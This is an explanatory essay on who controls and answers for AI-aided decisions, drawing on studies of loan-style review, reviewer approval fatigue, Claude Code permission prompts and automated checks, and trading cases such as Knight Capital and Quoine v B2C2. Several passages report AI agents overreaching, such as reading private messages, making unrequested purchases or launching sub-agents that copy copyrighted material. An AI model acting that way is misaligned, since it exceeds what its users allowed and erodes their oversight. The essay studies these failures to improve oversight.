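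*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested how real people behave by asking 60 students to play quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. In each trial, the student saw a rectangle representing a product. Defective products tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped. A small square showed the system's verdict, red for defective or green for intact. The student accepted or rejected the product and immediately learned whether this was correct.

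For half the students, the lengths overlapped so much that the students judged them poorly. The other half had an easier task. Every student worked with both a weak system, which was right about 69 per cent of the time, and a strong one, which was right about 87 per cent of the time.

| Student | System | Predicted causal share | Measured causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak judge | Weak | 69% | 77% |
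| Weak judge | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong judge | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong judge | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The model ranked the four combinations correctly, and its predictions were close for two of them. It was badly wrong about weak judges with a strong system, who should have relied on the system for nearly everything but accounted for almost half of the variation themselves. As a result, they were less accurate than the system alone. Their sensitivity with its help was 2.0, while the system's own was 2.3, which corresponds very roughly to 84 correct answers in 100 instead of 87. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability.

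So a larger causal share is not always better. These students influenced the results, but often by overruling a system that was right. A regulator who required reviewers to have a minimum causal share could cause more mistakes.

In a further experiment, 30 other students, all weak judges, worked with two strong systems that differed only in their thresholds. One threshold suited the students' task. The other was set so cautiously to avoid missing defects that the system also flagged 65 per cent of the good products, and only about half of its red squares were correct. The model predicted that the students' share would be 12 per cent with the well-matched system and 73 per cent with the overcautious one. The measured shares were 43 and 85 per cent.

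The students were sensible to rely less on a system that raised so many false alarms, but their sensitivity with its help was only 1.0, the same as they could have managed alone. Whoever sets a system's threshold therefore partly determines how much influence its reviewers have, and can increase that influence by making the system less useful to them. A bank that wanted to advertise a high level of human involvement could do so by choosing a bad threshold.

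Loan officers may behave differently from these students. The students had a simple task and found out after every trial whether they had been right, but a loan officer seldom learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The students' ratings of how much they were contributing closely followed the measured shares across all six conditions. With less feedback, officers might find their contribution harder to judge.

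### Control over a single decision

The woman who scored 611 is suing over one refusal, but a causal share can't be calculated for a single decision because estimating the probabilities takes many decisions. Douer and Meyer (2023) suggest two other measures for such cases in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*.

One measure of a person's control is their share of the information behind the decision. An investigator works out what the officer should have believed from only the system's information, only the officer's own information, and both together. If the combined estimate is close to the one from the system's information alone, the officer contributed little.

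Suppose that one applicant in ten defaults. The model's "decline" alone would raise this woman's estimated risk of default to 50 per cent, and her file alone would raise it to 14 per cent. Together they raise it to 60 per cent. That is much nearer to 50 than to 14, and the officer's share works out at about 17 per cent.

The other measure is how reasonable the officer's action was, given everything the officer knew at the time. It compares the action's expected value with that of the best available action, and equals 1, its maximum, if the officer chose the best one. If refusing the loan was the best choice at a 60 per cent risk of default, the officer scores 1 for reasonableness despite having contributed little of the information. Conversely, someone may have had a lot of influence and used it badly.

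Keeping these measures separate helps with cases like that of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive and the co-heads of its equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be correct. If most such warnings are false alarms, ignoring this one may have been reasonable, even if acting on it would have limited the losses.

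Investigators would find these measures hard to apply. They can usually see what someone did but not what that person believed, so they would have to reconstruct the probabilities afterwards. A bank and a refused applicant would probably reconstruct them differently.

### Control as getting what one aims for

The tests so far start from an individual decision. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from goals. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the goals would not come about anyway. (Nobody controls the sunrise.) Whoever is in control may be one person, a company or a looser group, and needs four things:

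- The ability to set goals and to change them when they fail. A bank can decide what proportion of its loans may default, and revise the figure in a recession.
- A working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The bank counts its defaults every month, decides whether there are too many, and moves the cut-off.
- Enough capacity to respond to whatever happens, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heating system that works in mild weather but not in a blizzard lacks it, and so does a bank with one reviewer for a thousand disputed refusals a day.
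- Parts whose goals are in line with those of the whole. If the bank pays officers by the number of files they close, they have a reason to approve recommendations unread, whatever the bank would prefer.

Chin and colleagues distinguish the capacity a system has from the capacity it will use. The loan officer's power to reverse refusals adds little to the bank's control if the bank's rules discourage officers from using it.

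On this account, someone can control one goal but not another. A delivery company can make sure parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver takes a corner. Likewise, the bank may have excellent control over its default rate and very little over how many good customers it turns away. It learns when a borrower defaults, but not when someone it refused would have repaid, so the control loop for wrongful refusals has no sensing. If the bank's chief executive told a court that the bank was in control of its lending, the woman's lawyer could fairly ask whether the executive meant defaults or wrongful refusals.

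This account includes the bank and the vendor, which the causal share left out, but it doesn't produce a number. Chin and colleagues deliberately let what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goals. This is sensible for a theory that has to cover thermostats, companies and, later in the paper, humanity as a whole. It is less suitable for a dispute, because a company could always claim to be in control by choosing an easy goal.

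### Maps of who influenced whom

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts draw an Operational Agency Graph, a diagram of the people, organisations and AI agents involved in a harm. Arrows between them show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label for the kind of influence, such as a design choice or an instruction, and a weight of heavy, moderate or light.

The weight given to a person's action depends on whether it gave the AI a legally dubious goal, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether there were reasonable safeguards. Much of the evidence would come from the AI system's design documents and logs.

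In the main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The arrow from the developer to CreatorBot would be heavy if the developer had rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly, had seen test reports of illegal copying, and had installed only a crude list of blocked websites. The arrow from the user would be light if the request was innocent, and lighter still if CreatorBot was built to launch other agents without telling the user. But it would be heavy if the user had told CreatorBot to get around a competitor's access restrictions.

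They apply the same method to a real accident in October 2023, when a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Cruise's software mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Nobody was in the driver's seat, so the decisive arrow runs from Cruise to its software.

These weights measure fault more than control. CreatorBot would have done nothing without the user's request, so the innocent user passes the counterfactual test but still gets a light arrow. Mukherjee and Chang say in a footnote that their framework does not address causation in fact, which a claimant would have to prove separately. They also accept that a court has to judge the weights for itself, and two judges could easily disagree.

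The result also depends on what the person drawing the graph includes. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) use similar diagrams to analyse robots and cars in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, and warn that this kind of modelling is highly subjective. In their example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a graph that showed only the safety driver and the car would leave out an important decision by Uber's developers, who had disabled the car's collision-avoidance function because it interfered with the computer's driving.

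### Whom people pick as the cause

Judges and juries often rely on common sense when they decide what caused a harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) therefore studied how ordinary people divide causality between humans and AI. In five online experiments, British and American participants read about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts, or about a human who did so at an AI's request. They rated how much each party had caused the losses, from 0 to 100.

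When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, participants gave the AI an average rating of about 80 and the user about 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average ratings were 82 for the user and 62 for the AI. These participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, so the counterfactual test alone doesn't explain their ratings. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people look for whoever acted knowingly and freely.

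Participants judged humans more harshly than AIs. When the roles were reversed, and a human chose to hack after an AI had only asked for money, participants rated the human above 90 and the AI below 30. Adding a developer who had skipped the security tests lowered the ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI. Participants thought the developer was about as much of a cause as the AI, even though the developer was much further from the theft.

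In their final experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's average rating was 25, down from 51 in the earlier experiment with a single AI system. The user had made the same request and had the same power to withhold it, which makes this the hardest result to reconcile with the view that common sense tracks control. These were short fictional stories, and a real jury would hear evidence and argument from both sides. Still, a lawyer who presented an AI agent as a collection of parts might make the user seem less of a cause without changing what the user could have done.

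## Does the person who approves an AI decision make it?

When a loan officer clicks "approve recommendation", the bank's records show that a human decided. The click is a sign-off, a person's formal approval of an output or action that an AI system proposes. But an officer who sees only a score and the word "decline" may be approving a decision that the vendor and the bank made long before.

### Why a person has to approve

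According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, regulators reason that if a machine makes a mistake, a human should be there to step in, correct it and absorb the responsibility. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to disregard or override a high-risk system's output. In an international report on managing AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe similar guidance from Singapore that a person should approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions before an agent takes them. Companies have also built such checkpoints into their products. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, and one of Amazon's tools lets users accept a proposed action or change its details.

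Catching mistakes and absorbing responsibility are separate jobs. A reviewer who never catches a mistake can still take the blame for one.

### What a reviewer needs in order to decide

To decide a case, a reviewer needs some information from outside the AI system, enough time to consider it, the authority to refuse, and confidence that nobody will punish them for refusing.

Independent information is sometimes impossible to get. Suppose a hospital buys a model because it detects tumours from pixel patterns that doctors can't see. Htin points out that verifying the result is beyond a doctor's eyesight. Information can also come too late. People tend to agree with a recommendation they saw before forming their own view, which psychologists call anchoring. Htin therefore suggests that judges enter their reasoning before seeing a defendant's algorithmic risk score.

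People can quickly run out of time to review an AI agent's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and the agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn, which would take roughly ten minutes to read.

A person can have authority over a decision on paper and still be penalized for using it. Htin describes social workers who use predictive algorithms in child welfare cases. If they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for that too. A loan officer may face a smaller penalty every day if disagreeing with the model means writing a justification and taking a call from a manager.

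### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems can similarly protect the technology's reputation, because when the system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control. Porter and colleagues' "liability sink" applies much the same idea to legal liability.

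One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it handed control to the pilots, and the plane also lost the automatic protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the way out of a stall is to push it down. The angle soon became so extreme that the computer discarded the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The controls gave neither pilot any sense of what the other was doing. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

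American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and was starting to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. The junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated Airbuses, so they had little practice flying by hand. Elish contrasts how widely control was spread with an American aviation rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and [...] the final authority as to" the operation of an aircraft.

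Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. They had the causal power that control requires, but they no longer understood the situation, partly because of how other people had designed the cockpit. The case also has limited bearing on the law, because Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability, and the official French investigation did list design and training among the causes.

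Operators do not always take the blame, however. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands in a certain way. Investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer's software before the press reported the accidents, and reporters blamed the computer. Elish suggests that operators are most exposed to blame right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

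### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot guide instead of taking a clearly marked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. People can also trust a system too little, as Douer and Meyer's students did when they overruled one that judged rectangles better than they did. Neither group had a good sense of when to trust the machine.

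*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when it fails. An agent's user also has to do their own work while checking the agent's. After many harmless requests for permission, users develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. Their skills fade as the agent does more of the work. Companies may then use the careless approvals as feedback to train later agents, which would reinforce the problem.

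This position paper reviews other people's research, much of it on older kinds of automation or chatbots. It gives good reasons to expect worse oversight of agents but doesn't measure how much worse.

Feeling responsible for an AI system may not make people much more likely to step in when it fails. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of traffic. Respondents generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

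### What people approve

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well ordinary users supervise an agent. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry followed a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent tried to take 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went further than the user had asked.

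One group approved or denied every action. For another group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The remaining participants first wrote their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

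| Permission system | Participants | Overreaching actions approved when asked | All overreaching actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant reviews every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| AI model refers some actions to participant | 44 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| Participant writes rules first | 35 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 148 of 245 (60.4%) |

The approval rate of 66.8 per cent is not directly comparable with the other two. Everyone in the other groups had to decide about all seven overreaching actions, but the rule-writers decided only about those that their "ask" rules sent back to them. Their "never" rules had already blocked 31 actions, and their "allow" rules had let 15 through. For example, someone who forbade the agent to read private information was not asked about it, so the rate does not include that refusal. The last column includes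 every overreaching action, and the rule-writers still have the worst result. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, their gap from the group that reviewed everything remained statistically reliable, but their gap from the group with the AI model did not.

The group that approved 40 per cent of overreaching actions also approved 94 per cent of the actions that the tasks required, so its members were clearly telling the two apart. Some of the overreaching actions may also have been sensible to approve. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. A person who knowingly accepts unrequested help has made a decision. It is harder to say that some rule-writers made a decision when they approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. Participants in all three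 groups reported feeling highly in control.

People did much worse in a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Code and described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

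Anthropic had a reason to want human review to look bad, because it published these figures when it was making the automated check the default. Its testers also had no code of their own to lose. Even so, the gap between 13.6 per cent and the roughly 60 per cent that Yan's most careful group refused is too large to ignore. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of 18 actions, more than a third of which were overreaching, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a stream of harmless technical ones. The testers' task is closer to what people who supervise coding agents do.

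Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in each reviewer's first tenth of reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

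Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the pattern best, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more. The drop in comments is consistent with either explanation, because reviewers also write fewer comments when they find fewer problems.

### Whether control has gone or moved

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to stop approving each step and supervise in other ways. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still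 monitor the agent but step in only when they need to.

That is plausible, but the figures could have another explanation. Users who approve every action in advance have little reason to interrupt, so interruptions should rise when they stop doing so, even if they watch no more closely than before. In 32 per cent of interruptions, the largest share, users steered the agent by supplying missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt. An interruption also can't undo a sent email, although only 0.8 per cent of actions in a separate sample of about a million appeared to be irreversible.

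Users seem to have more control before the work starts. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. An AI model counted these decisions by reading the transcripts. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and users are shown far fewer of them.

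So users now exercise some of their control when they set the task and its limits, rather than when the agent acts. This earlier control covers less. A user who asks an agent to free up disk space chooses the goal, but if the agent chooses which files to delete, the user may have no say in the choice that does harm. And when an automated check replaces the user's approval, much of the power to stop a bad command passes to the company that designed the check.

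Users don't always decide early when they can, either. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was waiting for an answer. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped every overreaching action of that kind without blocking anything the tasks required. Only 10 of the 35 rule-writers chose it, although they couldn't have known it would work this well when they set their rules.

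### Does a duty to oversee make breach inevitable?

Htin argues that a regulator who requires people to do something they can't do reliably is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. If a person must oversee an AI system that nobody can oversee well, running the system is enough to put someone in the wrong, and the reviewer becomes liable for a failure that was bound to happen.

Negligence law requires a reviewer to take reasonable care, not to catch every error. In *Nettleship v Weston*, a learner driver had to meet the standard of a competent driver. By analogy, a reviewer who misses an error that nearly every competent reviewer would miss has arguably taken reasonable care.

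Htin uses a formula associated with the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an employee who supervises an agent gets 200 permission prompts a day, and it takes three minutes to check each one properly. That is ten hours of work, which costs £400 at £40 an hour. If the day's prompts carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a £100,000 loss, the expected loss is £100. The burden is greater than the expected loss, so the employee is not negligent for failing to check every prompt, even on the day a dangerous one gets through.

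If the employer could have paid £20 a day for an automated check that stops 89 per cent of dangerous commands, it would have been negligent not to, because the check would prevent £89 of expected loss a day. The employer would have committed that breach when it set up the system. Htin similarly proposes that deployers should count as negligent if they put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities, and that developers should have to show that people can oversee what they build.

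The worry about reviewers is more serious in practice than in theory, because a judge who knows that an accident happened may find it hard to believe that a careful person would have missed the warning. Htin thinks this hindsight bias is especially damaging in AI cases, because experts often can't reconstruct why the system failed and the court has little besides the outcome to go on.

People can oversee these systems under some conditions. Anthropic's testers did badly at spotting a single dangerous command in a long series, but Yan's participants did much better with a few clearly described actions. A legal duty could specify the kind of review that people can do.

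### Signs of a real sign-off

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks classify an AI agent by what its reviewers do, whatever the software's settings require. Suppose the settings make a person approve every important action, but the logs show reviewers accepting everything by reflex. The bank would then have to reclassify the agent as one that handles the whole task and asks for help only when it needs it. Their proposal is a working draft, and it relies on several kinds of evidence:

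- Time spent. An officer who approves a twenty-page file in three seconds hasn't read it. Long times prove less. The code reviewers that Yu and colleagues studied took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, probably because the code sat in a queue for longer. A bank should measure how long the officer had the file open.
- Edits and refusals. A reviewer who sometimes changes or rejects a proposal is probably reading at least some of them. As with the causal share, though, the number alone proves little. It matters whether the refusals fall on the bad proposals.
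- Planted errors caught. The bank inserts wrong but harmless proposals among the real ones, intercepts any that the reviewer approves, and counts how many the reviewer stopped.

Planted errors are the best evidence of whether a loan officer is deciding applications, because the bank knows the right answers. Two officers might have the same ordinary record, each reversing 13 of 1,000 recommendations and spending about the same time on each file. If the bank then plants 20 wrong recommendations over several weeks, and one officer catches 17 while the other catches 2, only the first was deciding the applications.

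The test has to resemble the reviewer's normal work. Errors that are too obvious will make the reviewer seem more capable than they are, and a reviewer who knows about the test will probably pay more attention than usual. The bank should also plant some errors late in a long shift, since Anthropic's testers performed worst after many prompts.

Even an officer who catches nearly every planted error may approve real ones if managers discourage refusals. To find out, the bank would have to look beyond the approval log and check how often managers reverse an officer's refusals and whether officers who refuse more often get worse appraisals.

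## Who decides an automated trade, and who answers for it?

In automated trading, software reads market data and sends orders to an exchange, often within milliseconds. Nobody approves each order, whereas a loan officer can at least open an applicant's file. People decide beforehand what the software may do, and they can stop it once they notice a problem.

### How an order reaches the market

Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares. Its strategy, which programmers wrote or a program learned from data, produces the order. Other software rejects the order if it exceeds the firm's risk limits, such as a maximum order size. A router then splits this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to whichever exchanges have shares for sale. The exchanges match the child orders with sellers and report back, and the firm's staff see the new position on a screen.

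| Stage | Who can change the outcome | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Programmers and managers | Days or months before the trade |
| Risk limits | Risk staff, who set them in advance | Software applies them in a fraction of a second |
| Routing | Staff who can disconnect the router | Minutes, if they know what is wrong |
| Matching | The exchange, through automatic pauses | Seconds or less |
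| After the trade | Staff who watch positions, and exchanges that can cancel trades | Minutes to days |

Only the automatic safeguards work as fast as the orders. A person with a stop button can limit the damage, but must first work out which program to stop.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its router flooded the market with unintended orders. The software followed fixed instructions and did not learn, so the case shows that this can happen even when people wrote every line of the program.

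*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 its programmers wrote new code that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

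When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which no longer had anything to stop it. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million.

The SEC's findings strongly suggest that Knight had control earlier and failed to use it, rather than that it lacked control. Double-checking the servers could have prevented the episode. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading began, Knight's own systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight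 hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order.

During the 45 minutes, Knight's staff could have disconnected the router, but they didn't know enough to use that power well. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. They tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

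The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, addresses control at this earlier stage. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have safeguards reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset limits on credit or capital. It must review the safeguards regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. Knight settled the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $12 million, under 3 per cent of what it had already lost in the market.

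The SEC penalised Knight mainly for missing safeguards, and Knight was the party that could have installed them. Answerability and control match well here, if control means control over the settings and limits. They match less well for the chief executive, who signed the certificate for 2012 without noticing that it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements. The head of a firm can sign a certificate with as little knowledge as a loan officer clicking a button. Britain also relies on named senior managers.

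### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Knight bore most of the losses from its own mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2*, one firm's mistake gave another firm a windfall, and judges had to decide whether a trade that no human had seen was binding.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2, an English company, traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how the two companies' programs interacted:

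1. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program had been placing nearly all the orders that kept Quoine's market supplied, so the list of open orders slowly emptied.
2. By 19 April the list was so thin that Quoine's platform calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether, a cryptocurrency, that they had borrowed. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available, without contacting them.
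3. B2C2's software normally based its prices on other traders' orders. As there were too few, it fell back on a "deep price" that Boonen had programmed for such a situation, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.
4. The platform matched the two sides in 13 trades. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether that was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made a completed order irreversible. Quoine replied that the contracts were invalid because its two customers had bought by mistake.

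In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side didn't know but ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. These rules are hard to apply when neither side was aware of the trade as it happened. Four of the five judges decided that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether, when he programmed the deep price, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake.

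The trial judge had looked at Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the code. The majority also considered his state of mind from then until the contract was made, because otherwise someone could discover a mistake while a program was running, leave it running, and keep the profit.

Boonen passed the test. He had included the deep price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price unlikely, and he knew nothing of Quoine's fault until they were over. The majority also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake, because they thought the customers had been wrong about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, though the court rejected a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin on trust.

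Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He proposed asking what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. That was easy to answer, because Boonen himself had e-mailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and thought it artificial to ask whether a programmer had foreseen this particular kind of accident many months before it happened.

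The majority found Mance's approach artificial too. Both sides had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not bargained for a last look at the terms, so a court shouldn't imagine one for them. Mance is persuasive about the fairness of this result, but reversing automated trades can be harder than it sounds. Before Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody relied on those sales in court, but in another case, similar sales to innocent buyers might have prevented a reversal.

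Quoine had the most control over the accident, since it could have updated its program or set a limit on abnormal prices. It had posted a notice saying that it might cancel trades at "aberrant" values, but hadn't drawn enough attention to the notice for it to become part of its contract with users. B2C2 sued over the cancellation, not the forgotten update. The cancellation was the only decision about the trades that a person made after seeing the prices. The two customers were in a worse position because the platform had bought for them without asking and they were bound by the result, although they had chosen to trade with borrowed money.

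### When nobody wrote the response

The majority could examine Boonen's mind because B2C2's program was deterministic, which the Singapore Court of Appeal used to mean that it always gave the same output for the same input and couldn't develop responses of its own. A judge could trace an offer of 10 bitcoin back to the instruction that produced it and ask Boonen why he had written that instruction. The trial judge had warned that the law would need to develop for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time.

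The court's definition combines repeatability with responses written by a programmer, but a system can have the first without the second. Once engineers stop training a neural network, it can give exactly the same output every time it receives the same input. But its responses came out of the training, and no programmer chose them individually, so nobody can explain the price as Boonen could. In *Quoine*, it mattered more that someone had written the response than that the program would repeat it.

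Courts could adapt the majority's test. If engineers had seen their program make absurd offers in thin markets during testing and released it anyway, they would have known much of what Boonen didn't. The majority also counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which would cover a deployer who watched the absurd trades and did nothing.

If neither the engineers nor the deployer knew anything, however, the firm could keep the windfall. A firm might then do better in court by understanding its software less. The court treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which discourages firms from avoiding knowledge on purpose, but ignorance about a learning program is often sincere. Mance's test avoids this problem because a judge can apply it without finding anyone who foresaw the trade. For the same reason, losing under his test would not show that a firm controlled its program.

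The English dispute *Tyndaris v VWM* concerned a system that was supposed to learn, but it never reached these questions. Tyndaris, an investment manager, had used a supercomputer system called K1 to trade for VWM, the company of Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Kin-kan. K1 searched news and social media for signs of investors' mood and used them to predict movements in American share futures. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that K1 had lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million.

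VWM's main complaint was that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. This was a shrewd choice, because proving misrepresentation would have required VWM to show what people at Tyndaris had said about the system and its testing, not why K1 made a particular trade. The parties settled before trial, so no judge decided whether the claims were false or who had controlled the trades. Tyndaris was legally answerable for what it had told a client, so a finding against it would have revealed little about what happened on the day of the loss.

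### Results that no single firm chose

Knight and Quoine could each trace their trouble to a mistake in their own systems, but it is harder to find someone in control when many firms' programs react to one another.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss within minutes. In their joint report that September, the SEC and the American futures regulator traced this "flash crash" partly to a mutual fund company selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, for a net purchase of only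 about 200.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. None of the trading firms had chosen the fall or could easily have stopped it alone, but the exchange could interrupt it. Control over the firms' combined result lay mainly in the exchange's safeguard.

No firm had to answer for the crash as a whole. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from home in west London, with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. His offence was deceptive trading on that day and many others, and people still disagree about how much his trading contributed to the crash.

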